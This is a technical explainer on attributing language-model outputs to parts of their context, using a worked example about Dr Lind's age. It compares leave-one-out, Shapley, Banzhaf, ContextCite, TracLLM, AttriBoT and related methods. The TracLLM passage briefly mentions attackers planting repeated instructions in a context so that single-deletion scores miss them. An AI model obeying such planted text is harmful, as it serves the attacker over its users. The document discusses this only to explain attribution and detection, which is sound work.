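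In one of their examples, removing an "and" changed the most likely next word. With the full context, that word was "complete", at 14.4 per cent. Without the "and", "complete" fell to 8.5 per cent, while "significant" stayed at 12.1 per cent and took first place. The leave-one-out score of "and" is only 0.53, because the probability of "complete" fell by less than half, but a system that always picks the most likely word would have written "significant" instead. The text can therefore change when the score is small, and it can stay the same when the score is large, since a word can fall from 99 to 50 per cent and still be the most likely.

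Bouke's experiment also compared the two kinds of measure, and the drop in the log-probability of the written sentence was better at finding unsupported sentences. With a 14-billion-parameter model computing the probabilities, this drop separated supported from unsupported sentences with a success rate of 0.745 when the whole context was removed, and about 0.71 when one of five chunks was. The two versions based on Jensen–Shannon divergence reached 0.65 and 0.61, no better than a simple measure of how predictable the sentence was (0.66). These results are weaker evidence about causes, because the human labels record whether the documents support a sentence, and the models that computed the probabilities had not written the answers.

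In research on reasoning, Wei and colleagues score the written step, whereas an earlier method called Thought Anchors uses KL divergence at each of the step's tokens.

### The link to mutual information

The leave-one-out score has the same form as a quantity from information theory. The pointwise mutual information between a fact and a step measures how much more probable the step is when the fact is known than when it is not:

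PMI(step; fact) = log [P(step given the fact and the rest) / P(step given the rest)]

If the two are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) models its score on PMI, comparing the probability of a translated sentence, or of one word in it, with and without the surrounding text.

The difficulty is in the denominator. In probability theory, "given the rest" leaves the content of the fact unknown, which is not the same as deleting the fact. The probability of the step is then an average over everything the fact might have said:

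P(step given the rest) = sum over every possible version f′ of the fact of P(f′ given the rest) × P(step given f′ and the rest)

Suppose that, without fact A, the rest of the prompt leaves ten birth years equally likely, from 1946 to 1955. With 1950 in the prompt, the model writes the step with a probability of 0.60, and with any other year it practically never does. Averaged over the ten years, the probability is 0.06, so the PMI is log(0.60 / 0.06), or 2.30. But when the analyst deletes fact A, the model gives the step a probability of 0.03, so the leave-one-out score is 3.00. When the prompt gives no birth year, the model does not necessarily average over the ten possible years, and may write about something other than her age.

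Covert and colleagues show that the match with information theory is exact only under this kind of averaging. A score based on the log-probability of one outcome then equals the PMI up to a constant, and a score based on the whole distribution corresponds to a KL divergence. Few analysts remove facts this way, because they would need the possible versions of the fact and their probabilities. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes an easier variant that draws the missing value from its overall distribution, ignoring the other inputs. For fact A, this could produce a birth year of 1980 for someone who joined in 1985. The paper notes that accounting for the other inputs requires more complex and error-prone estimation.

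Some models, such as BERT, come closer to the ideal because they were trained on sentences with masked words, so a mask indicates a word that is present but unknown. A chat model has no comparable training for a deleted sentence. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) uses BERT to estimate the PMI between two words in a sentence by comparing the probability of one word when the other is visible and when it is masked.

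A second condition must hold for the score to describe real facts as well as the model. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) builds on an average score of this kind, which equals the true mutual information only if the models match the underlying probabilities perfectly. If either condition fails, a score of 3.00 still measures exactly how much the deletion lowered this model's probability for the step, but it is only a rough estimate of the information that the birth year carries about the age.

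### When the model gives no probabilities

Many commercial models return only text. Some services also give probabilities, but only for the few most likely tokens at each position. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that these probabilities may not be enough, because removing an important fact can make the original wording so unlikely that its tokens are no longer among those listed.

The alternative is to generate a new answer without the fact and compare it with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this with the same subtraction as before, replacing the log-probability with a measure of similarity between the two texts. They tested five such measures:

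- the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning
- BERTScore, which matches the words of one text to those of the other by their meaning in context
- BARTScore, the probability that a second language model gives to the original text after reading the new one
- a close relative of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model
- the odds, according to a model trained to judge such questions, that one text logically follows from the other

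The test of whether these measures could stand in for log-probability used two small models that do reveal their probabilities. DistilBART summarised 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. The pieces of each text were scored with every measure, and the resulting rankings were compared on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scoring methods sometimes remove two or three pieces together, so the results may not hold exactly for leave-one-out.

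| Rankings compared | XSUM summaries | SQuAD answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only measures with log-probability | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| Text-only measures with one another | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.89 |

The text-only measures agree with one another much more than with log-probability, so they measure something different. One likely reason is that, like the test by Zhou and colleagues, they miss a fact that only raises the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. They can also score two answers as different when only the phrasing has changed, as with the two answers about Beyoncé's birthplace. A similarity measure may also make the opposite mistake and rate "Dr Lind was 36 when she joined" as nearly identical to the original, although the one word that matters has changed.

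In a further test, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pieces of each article, up to a fifth of its tokens, and recorded how much the output changed from the original. Rankings based on log-probability did well even when the change was scored with a text-only measure, so the researchers recommend log-probability wherever it is available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to log-probability, and embedding similarity was about as good.

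The same test supports the leave-one-out score itself. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the better of two more elaborate methods that remove several pieces at a time. The best results ranged from about 14 to 63 points.

The researchers also asked two models to rank the pieces that had mattered most for their summaries, and compared these rankings with leave-one-out. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, leave-one-out scored 18.9 against 9.5 for the model's own ranking when the measure was log-probabilities, and 14.2 against 12.4 when it was BARTScore. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which they could test only with BARTScore, the two methods tied at 13.5 on a second set of news articles. Each test used the same measure to produce the leave-one-out ranking and to judge it, which favours leave-one-out, so DeepSeek-V3's own ranking did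 well to tie.

People's impressions conflict with the recommendation. Of the 88 practitioners whom Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked to compare explanations of DistilBART's summaries, 57 per cent thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35 per cent chose the log-probability version. The participants could not see what the model had used, so they were judging which explanation looked convincing. Their preference gives an analyst with access to probabilities little reason to stop using them.

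Text-only scoring also takes more computation per removal, because the model has to generate a new answer token by token instead of running a single forward pass. If the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, two answers to the same prompt will differ even when no fact is removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most likely token. If a service doesn't allow that, the analyst has to generate several answers with the fact and several without it, then check that answers differ more between the two groups than within each group.

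## Facts that repeat each other or work only together

A leave-one-out score can be close to zero even for a fact the step depends on, if another sentence in the prompt contains the same information. Conversely, when a step needs two facts together, deleting either one has most of the effect of deleting both, so the two scores add up to more than the facts' joint contribution.

### When the prompt contains the same fact twice

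Suppose the prompt about Dr Lind also contains fact A2, "The newsletter gives Dr Lind's year of birth as 1950." Another invented model writes the usual step, "Dr Lind was 35 when she joined", with these probabilities:

| Prompt | Probability of the step | Score of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 0.60 | |
| Without A | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Without A2 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Without A and A2 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

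Removing both sentences about the birth year makes the step 20 times less probable, so the model does depend on the prompt for the year. Removing either one alone has about as little effect as removing the mention of Oslo did, so an analyst who tried only single removals might conclude that the model remembered Dr Lind's age from its training.

Retrieval systems often return repeated facts, because passages that match the same question tend to overlap. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reproduces this redundancy by adding partial or near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to prompts. The paper reports that redundant context exposes structural failures in methods based on marginal effects, the effects of adding or removing one piece at a time.

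Repetition can also be deliberate. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing an output back to texts in a long context, considers attackers who plant texts to make a model write what they want. If an attacker plants the same instruction three times, deleting any one copy leaves the other two in place, so all three may score close to zero.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires reach a house at the same moment, and either would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, which is the simplest test for a cause and one that courts also use, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. With only one of the fires, the house would still have burned down, so neither fire counts as a cause. The leave-one-out score is a graded version of this test, and it fails for the same reason when two facts would each be enough to produce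 the output.

Legal theorists have proposed a fix called the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the example, A and B by themselves are nearly sufficient for the step, but B alone is not, so A counts as a cause, and so does A2 by the same reasoning. The test gives only a yes or a no, but most of the remedies below use its central idea of examining what a fact does when other facts are missing.

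Removal cannot show whether the model used both sentences or only one. It may have taken the year from A and used A2 only when A was removed. Philosophers call this preemption and distinguish it from overdetermination, where both sentences contribute, but either could produce exactly the probabilities in the table.

### When a step needs two facts together

The three-fact prompt from the previous section, which has no A2, shows the opposite problem. A scored 3.00 and B scored 2.30, which add up to 5.30. Suppose that deleting both lowers the step's probability from 0.60 to 0.02. The joint score is then only 3.40. The step becomes 30 times less probable, whereas the sum of the single scores would imply 200 times.

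Once A is gone, the model can no longer work out the age, so losing B as well makes little further difference.

*TracLLM* describes both situations in game-theory terms, with each text as a player. In a "unanimity game", the output depends on several texts together, as when a model combines two texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. In an "existence game", one text is enough to produce the output.

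For two facts, a simple subtraction shows which situation applies:

interaction = score of the one + score of the other − joint score

The interaction is 1.90 for A and B, and −2.91 for A and A2. A positive value means that the facts depend on each other, a negative value means that either can replace the other, and zero means that their effects add.

This test doesn't scale well, because a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and each pair needs its own forward pass. Testing pairs also fails when a fact appears three times, since deleting any two copies leaves the third.

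### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the gains of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the facts, and the gain is the step's log-probability. A fact's Shapley value is how much adding it to the prompt raises the log-probability, averaged over all possible orders of adding the facts one at a time.

With B and C always in the prompt, A and A2 can arrive in two orders:

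| Order of arrival | Rise from A | Rise from A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A2 | 2.96 | 0.03 |
| A2, then A | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Average | 1.51 | 1.49 |

Whichever sentence is added first produces nearly the whole rise, because the other then adds little. The two averages sum to the joint score of 3.00. For A and B in the three-fact prompt, the Shapley values of 2.05 and 1.35 sum to the joint score of 3.40.

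Let v(S) be the step's log-probability when the prompt contains only the facts in the set S. For n facts, the Shapley value of fact f is

φ(f) = sum over every set S of the other facts of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with f) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of facts in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before f.

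Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, set out the classical argument for this formula. It is the only way of dividing the total that has all four of the following properties:

- The scores add up to the total effect of all the facts.
- Two facts with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A fact that never makes a difference scores zero.
- If the total is the sum of two quantities, each fact's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

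A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the last property implies that a fact's Shapley value for the sentence is the sum of its values for the individual tokens.

These properties make the division fair, but a Shapley value may not match the effect of any actual deletion. Fact A's score of 1.51 averages a large effect and a negligible one, and deleting A from the full prompt lowers the log-probability by only 0.05.

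Repetition also lowers each sentence's score. If five sentences gave the birth year, each would score about 0.60, below the threshold of 0.69 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use for a relevant source, even though removing all five would make the step 20 times less probable. Researchers disagree about whether scores should be split this way. Splitting is correct under the equal-treatment property. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, however, uses a "duplicate split score" on which lower is better, because low values mean that a method suppresses redundancy.

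### How ContextCite fits a model to random ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also look at what a fact does when others are missing, but they don't go through orders of arrival. Their method, ContextCite, deletes random sets of facts and fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the step's probability from which facts are present. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d facts, usually sentences.
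2. Draw n random ablations. Each fact independently has a one-in-two chance of staying. Record the result as a list v₁ to v_d, with 1 for a fact that stays and 0 for one that goes.
3. For each ablation, run the model once over the shortened prompt and the original step, and read off the step's probability p.
4. Convert each p to its logit.
5. Fit the linear formula: predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d. The fitting procedure, LASSO, chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes.
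6. Report each weight w as the score of its fact.

The penalty makes the surrogate sparse by setting many small weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify it by observing that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The penalty also makes it possible to fit the surrogate with fewer ablations than facts. In one example they fitted 98 weights to 32 ablations. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would have matched the data perfectly.

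The prompt with A2 is small enough to list every ablation. Fact C has almost no effect, so it stays in throughout.

| Facts present besides C | Probability of the step | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| A | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| A2 | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| A and A2 | 0.06 | −2.75 |
| B | 0.03 | −3.48 |
| A and B | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| A2 and B | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| A, A2 and B | 0.60 | 0.41 |

If the analyst fits the formula to all eight rows without the penalty, each fact's weight is the average logit of the rows that include it minus the average logit of the rows that don't. This is because each combination of the other facts appears equally often with and without it. The weights are 1.27 for A, 1.25 for A2 and 2.42 for B.

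This difference in averages is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. It is the average effect of adding a fact to each possible set of the other facts, with all sets counting equally. Random sampling approaches the same result as the number of ablations grows. The penalty shrinks the weights somewhat and makes some of them zero.

The Shapley value averages the same effects with different weights. It gives each set size the same total weight, so the single set that contains all the other facts counts as much as all the half-sized sets combined. With many facts, most possible sets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value mainly measures a fact's effect when about half the other facts are missing.

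The table below compares the scores on the log-probability scale.

| Fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| A2 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| B | 2.30 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| Sum | 2.39 | 3.40 | 3.85 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the total effect of the three facts, log(0.60 / 0.02) = 3.40. Fact A's value is lower than the earlier 1.51 because B can now be missing too, and the birth year is of little use without B. A ranked above B when the prompt gave the birth year only once. B now ranks first because it is as necessary as before, while either mention of the birth year can replace the other.

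With more copies, the two averages differ greatly. Suppose six sentences give the birth year, the joining date is always present, and the step loses 3.00 only when all six are gone. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 3.00 / 6, or 0.50. Its Banzhaf value is only 3.00 / 32, or about 0.09, because it matters only when the other five are missing, which is true of 1 set in 32. ContextCite would have trouble detecting the effect, because more likely than not, none of 32 random ablations would delete all six sentences.

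A linear surrogate can also predict badly when only two sentences repeat each other. In the example, the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.65 for the full prompt, 0.35 without A and 0.13 without both A and A2. The actual values are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.03. The formula gives each sentence a fixed effect, so it spreads the drop in probability over both deletions, when nearly all of it occurs at the second.

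Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sentences contain the same information. They recommend checking that the surrogate predicts held-out ablations before trusting its weights. They also found that the surrogate predicted random ablations less well when the removable pieces were single words, and suggest that words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

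The linear form often works well. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the model's answer. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

The same procedure can estimate Shapley values if the analyst changes how much each ablation counts in the fit. This version, called Kernel SHAP, gives most weight to ablations that keep very few or nearly all of the facts. With ten facts, an ablation that keeps nine counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with equal weighting by deleting the sentences each ranked highest and measuring the drop in log-probability. Equal weighting produced larger drops, especially when there were few ablations. This favours equal weighting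 for finding influential sentences, but the comparison doesn't test which method divides credit more fairly.

### Removing near-duplicates together

Another remedy is to find the repeated facts first and treat them as one. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGonite, a system that does this when answering questions about a company's internal web pages. RAGonite retrieves ten pieces of evidence, such as passages, lists and table rows, and groups those with nearly identical embeddings. It then removes each group in turn, generates new answers and measures how similar they are to the original answer. A group's contribution is one minus the average similarity.

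In the Dr Lind example, A and A2 would form one group with a log-probability score of 3.00, while B would score 2.30 alone. The group score measures the effect of the information A and A2 share, the birth year, but doesn't show how much either sentence mattered separately.

RAGonite converts the contributions into percentages in a way that exaggerates the differences between them. Without adjustment, the top group might get 20 per cent and five others about 16 per cent each. Saha Roy and colleagues thought this would look odd to users, so they added a setting that widens the gaps. In a sample explanation, a group of three pieces gets 67 per cent and a group of two gets 15 per cent, but at the value they chose for the setting, a difference of about 0.075 in contribution is enough to produce those shares.

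The results depend on how the facts are grouped. "Dr Lind turned 40 in 1990" gives the same birth year as fact A but may be worded too differently to join its group. "Born in 1950" and "born in 1955" look almost alike, but grouping them would hide that they push the answer in opposite directions.

RAGonite's way of storing evidence makes the problem harder. It stores each table both whole and row by row, and attaches neighbouring text to every piece, so the same fact can reach the prompt in pieces of very different lengths. Saha Roy and colleagues use a strict similarity threshold because larger groups would make the explanation too coarse. The threshold typically limits groups to two or three pieces, but it also leaves more of these repeats undetected.

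### Sets that are necessary and sufficient

Grouping handles repeated facts but not facts that work only in combination. Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues, in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, address both by scoring whole sets of sentences. They look for the smallest set r that meets two conditions, each within a small tolerance:

- Sufficiency: the answer is about as probable with r alone as with the full context.
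- Necessity: without r, the answer is about as improbable as with no context at all.

They measure how far a set falls short of each condition and combine the two shortfalls:

a(r) = α × [log P(without r) − log P(no context)] + (1 − α) × [log P(full context) − log P(r alone)]

P is the probability of the original answer, and α sets the weight of necessity relative to sufficiency. Lower scores are better. The next table applies the measure to the prompt with A2, using α = 0.5. Fact C stays in the prompt throughout, so "no context" here means C alone.

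| Set r | Shortfall in necessity | Shortfall in sufficiency | a(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.35 | 2.30 | 2.83 |
| B | 1.10 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| A and A2 | 0.41 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| A and B | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| A, A2 and B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A and B together are almost sufficient, since the step has a probability of 0.58 when only they are kept. They are not fully necessary, because removing them leaves A2, which makes the step slightly more probable than it is with no context. Only all three facts together meet both conditions exactly. A set needs only one copy of a repeated fact to be sufficient, but it may need every copy to be necessary.

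Scoring every possible set is impractical, so Pirenne and colleagues use a search called TreeFinder. It cuts the context into about six chunks, scores each chunk with a(r) and keeps the best three. It then cuts those into smaller chunks and repeats until it reaches single sentences. Discarded chunks stay in the context for later measurements but are no longer candidates. TracLLM also searches by dividing the context, but it deletes discarded chunks permanently, which changes the context in which it scores the remaining text.

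The researchers compared the methods on answers by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small open model with a long context window. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, the costs per answer were:

| Method | Forward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| TreeFinder | 46.9 | 5.72 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 5.84 |
| TracLLM | 293.3 | 25.6 |

TreeFinder needed more passes than ContextCite but took no longer, because half of its passes processed only the chunk under test. Its sets of up to three sentences scored worse than those of the other methods, but its larger sets scored better. On two collections of longer documents, LooGLE and LongBench-v2, no method was always the best, although TracLLM often came closest to the best achievable scores.

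Pirenne and colleagues also checked where each method ranked the five sentences that individually scored best on their measure. TreeFinder tended to misplace the top sentence but ranked the next four better than ContextCite did. ContextCite still ranked those four worse when given 50 to 100 ablations.

These tests favour TreeFinder because they use the measure it tries to minimise, so its mixed results are weaker than they look. Unlike the measure, the search can miss facts that work only together. It scores one chunk at a time, so if A and B fall in different chunks, neither looks sufficient, and the search may discard one before testing the pair. Pirenne and colleagues name better grouping of complementary sentences as future work. They also report that the two shortfalls can differ by a factor of ten, which makes α hard to set.

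### Shapley values against leave-one-out scores

Chen and colleagues compared Shapley values directly with leave-one-out scores. They wanted to shorten a retrieved context by keeping only its most useful sentences. Running a large model on many subsets would be too slow for that, so they trained a small network of about 3 million parameters to estimate the value of any set of sentences for a question. They trained it on human labels that mark which sentences support the right answer. The resulting scores are therefore closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution, and they don't show what caused any particular model to write its answer.

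Both methods used the same network, so only the scoring rule differed. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a supporting sentence ranks above an irrelevant one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Seconds, Shapley | Seconds, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.784 | 0.779 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| MS MARCO | 0.773 | 0.773 | 89.6 | 47.2 |

Leave-one-out was about as accurate and took roughly half the time. In another test, the methods had to find five relevant sentences hidden in a long text. Leave-one-out kept all five in 68.5 per cent of cases, averaged over three levels of shortening. Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders kept all five in 65.5 per cent, and needed around 500 orders to match leave-one-out, at 68.7 per cent.

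The advantage of Shapley values appeared in an example that the researchers built to contain repetition. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and for the name of the person who issued it. Here are seven of the ten sentences, in shortened form:

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose has changed to 8 mg | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose is in force | 0.1 | 0.8 |
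| Gu Ning issued the update | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg change | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The pharmacy stocks at most 200 vials | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The old manual gives 5 mg | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The four sentences that answer the question have about the same leave-one-out scores as the sentence about the pharmacy's stock limit. A system that used these scores to choose which sentences to keep could drop every mention of the dose and the name. The Shapley values clearly separate all four from the irrelevant sentence.

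This is one constructed case, and Chen and colleagues had trained the network to give supporting sentences higher Shapley values, which favoured the winning method. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic for repeated facts. On ordinary benchmarks, where repetition may be less common, the extra computation brought almost no improvement.

### Measuring interactions directly

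All these methods score each fact or group, but none shows which facts depend on each other. Other research estimates these interactions directly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses AND interactions, which are effects that occur only when every word in a set is present. In its example sentence, "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", and hiding either word removes that effect.

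For two facts, the AND interaction is the quantity calculated earlier, 1.90 for A and B. For larger sets, Chen and colleagues give the general formula under the name Harsanyi dividend:

Δ(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The dividend of a set of facts S is the value that arises only when all the facts in S are present, after subtracting what smaller combinations of those facts contribute. The dividends of all the subsets of S add up to v(S), so the dividends fully describe how the facts combine.

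AND interactions describe joint dependence compactly, but many are needed to describe repetition. If any one of six sentences is enough to supply the birth year, the formula produces a separate interaction for every combination of them, 63 in all. AND interactions are also sensitive to noise, as *SPEX* (2025) points out. The dividend of five facts is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 measured values, so small errors in each can build up.

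*SPEX* therefore estimates the coefficients of a Fourier transform instead. Each coefficient measures how the output varies with a particular combination of facts, averaged over all possible ablations, and small measurement errors cause only small errors in the coefficients. The coefficient of a single fact is half its Banzhaf value, apart from the sign, and Shapley values and interaction scores can also be calculated from the coefficients. The method is practical only if a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up designed to need fewer model runs, cites earlier evidence that this holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 pieces of input, while an earlier framework for interaction scores was limited to about 20.

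### Which score to use

Each of these scores measures the effect of a different change to the prompt, so the right one depends on the purpose. Leave-one-out scores are useful for shortening a prompt because they predict the effect of deleting one sentence. In the example, either A or A2 can be deleted, but the other then needs a new score because it is the only remaining source of the birth year.

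If the birth year turns out to be wrong, we need to know how much the answer depends on all mentions of it, so we have to remove A and A2 together. A reader who wants to check the answer quickly needs only a small sufficient set, such as A and B, even though A2 could replace A.

If payment is divided among the publishers of the sources, their shares must add up to the whole, as Shapley values do. A publisher that printed the same fact twice would then collect more than a rival that printed it once, which would give publishers a reason to repeat themselves.

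## Estimating the scores with fewer model runs and testing them

Every ablation score requires running the model again on changed prompts, which takes a lot of compute for long contexts. With n facts, leave-one-out scores take n + 1 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values take 2ⁿ, because they depend on every subset of the facts.

### What the scores cost for 100 sentences

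| Scores | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, with 32 to 256 ablations | 32 to 256 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders | about 2,000 |
| Joint deletion of every pair | 4,950 |
| Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion passes per second, the last row would take about 40 trillion years. Shapley values for any prompt of realistic length are therefore estimates.

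The amount of computation depends on the length of the text processed in each pass as well as the number of passes. Liu and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token. Leave-one-out scoring of 100 sentences processes 99 sentences 100 times, or 9,900 sentences in all, and doubling the length of the context roughly quadruples the computation. ContextCite's random ablations keep half the sentences on average, so 32 of them process about 1,600 sentences.

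### Faster leave-one-out scores

Liu and colleagues built a system called AttriBoT that approximates leave-one-out scores by combining shortcuts. The safest is caching. A language model reads from left to right, so its internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the analyst deletes sentence 60, the results for sentences 1 to 59 don't change, so the model can reuse the copies stored from the full prompt. Over all 100 deletions, this halves the number of sentences the model has to process, from 9,900 to 4,950. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

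Caching requires no assumptions about how the model uses the facts, and it changes the scores only by rounding errors. But it saves little computation for ContextCite, because a random ablation usually deletes one of the first few sentences, and the model then has to recompute everything after it.

Scoring large blocks before small ones saves more computation. AttriBoT first deletes whole paragraphs, one at a time, and joins those with the highest scores into a shorter context. It then deletes single sentences from that context. Suppose the 100 sentences form ten equal paragraphs and the analyst keeps two. The model processes 90 sentences ten times in the paragraph stage and 19 sentences 20 times in the sentence stage. The total is 1,280 sentences, about an eighth of the 9,900 processed when each sentence is deleted from the full context.

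This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails when a paragraph repeats itself. If one paragraph consists of fact A and its duplicate A2, the two sentences' scores add up to only 0.08, but deleting the paragraph lowers the step's log-probability by 3.00. This does little harm at this stage, because the paragraph's high score will probably keep it in. Duplicates in separate paragraphs are a bigger problem, because deleting either paragraph leaves the birth year in the prompt. Unless something else in those paragraphs matters, both can score close to zero and be dropped.

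Even when AttriBoT keeps the right paragraph, the resulting score may differ from the leave-one-out score for the original prompt. Suppose A and B share a paragraph and A2 is in another. Deleting A2's paragraph hardly affects the step, so AttriBoT discards that paragraph. Fact A is then the only source of the birth year in the shortened context, and deleting it lowers the step's probability from 0.58 to 0.03. This gives A a score of 2.96, while its exact leave-one-out score is 0.05. The 2.96 is a poor approximation of the exact score, but it is more informative about how the step depends on the birth year.

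Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. As with rewritten facts, the analyst should check that the step stays about as probable.

Using a smaller model as a stand-in reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how probable that answer is with and without each sentence. The speed-up is roughly the ratio of the models' sizes, so about 9 times when an 8-billion-parameter model stands in for a 70-billion-parameter one. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of these two models had a correlation of 0.94. With a 1-billion-parameter stand-in, the correlation was still 0.88. Stand-ins from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama, did somewhat worse.

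These correlations are high, but they come from questions whose answers are in the context. A small stand-in's scores could be misleading when the large model learned the answer in training. For example, the small model may need fact A to work out Dr Lind's age. Fact A would then score high, even though the large model's answer came from its training.

A safer variant uses the small model only to make a shortlist, which the large model then rescores. A shortlist of the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85 per cent of the sentences that the large model scored exceptionally high.

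Together, these methods can make scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that scoring the context then takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model needs to write the answer.

AttriBoT measures the loss of accuracy with mean average precision, which is higher when a ranking places the important sentences closer to the top. If there are two such sentences and a method ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, which averages to 0.75. When the rankings were compared with human labels of the relevant sentences in HotpotQA, the 300-fold speed-up lowered this measure by about 10 per cent. Agreement with the large model's own exact scores, which AttriBoT tries to reproduce, fell more.

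All three test datasets consist of questions about a document, and the answers tend to depend on few passages. A summary may draw on many paragraphs, in which case a method that keeps only a few would miss more of them.

### Searching by repeated division

*TracLLM* uses a similar search to reduce the cost of Shapley values:

1. Choose K, the number of facts to report, and keep halving the context until there are more than K blocks.
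2. Estimate a Shapley value for each block from random orders, treating the block as one fact.
3. Keep the K blocks with the highest values and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining block and go back to step 2, until every block is a single fact.

With K = 5, each round has at most ten blocks, so 20 random orders take at most 200 forward passes per round. A context of 100 sentences takes five rounds, or just under 1,000 passes, compared with about 2,000 for estimating Shapley values directly. A context of 1,000 sentences takes eight rounds, or about 1,600 passes, compared with 20,000. The reduction in passes is greater for longer contexts because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the context's length. For 100 sentences, leave-one-out takes only about a tenth as many passes as TracLLM and a twentieth as many as direct estimation.

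*TracLLM* also changes how the scores are averaged. A Shapley value averages a fact's effect over different orders of adding the facts, including many in which the fact can have little effect. For example, fact A has almost no effect on the step about Dr Lind's age if it is added before fact B. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20 per cent of a block's effects. The block's final score is the highest of this average, its leave-one-out score and the probability of the answer given that block alone. This makes influential texts easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are unsuitable for dividing credit.

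The paper proves that the search finds every responsible text if the output needs either all of those texts together or any one of them, K is at least as large as their number, and the Shapley values are exact. The proof also considers only whether each shortened prompt produces the same answer. The example with a repeated birth year doesn't meet these conditions, because the step needs B together with either A or A2. The proof gives reason to expect good results in simple cases, but other cases need to be tested.

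### Estimating all the scores at once

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose number of evaluations does not depend on the length of the context. The method assigns each fact a variable w that controls how much attention the model can give to the fact's tokens. At w = 0 the fact is fully present, and intermediate values reduce the attention it can receive. At w = 1 attention to the fact is blocked, so the method estimates the effect of blocking attention rather than of deleting text.

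The log-probability of the step is then a smooth function of all the dials, which a Taylor series can describe:

log P(w) = log P(full prompt) + sum of aᵢwᵢ + sum of aᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The coefficients aᵢ are the slopes at the full prompt, and a standard procedure called backpropagation computes all of them in a single run. Because the log-probability generally doesn't change in a straight line as a dial turns, the effect of removing fact i also depends on the higher terms that involve only its dial, such as aᵢᵢ.

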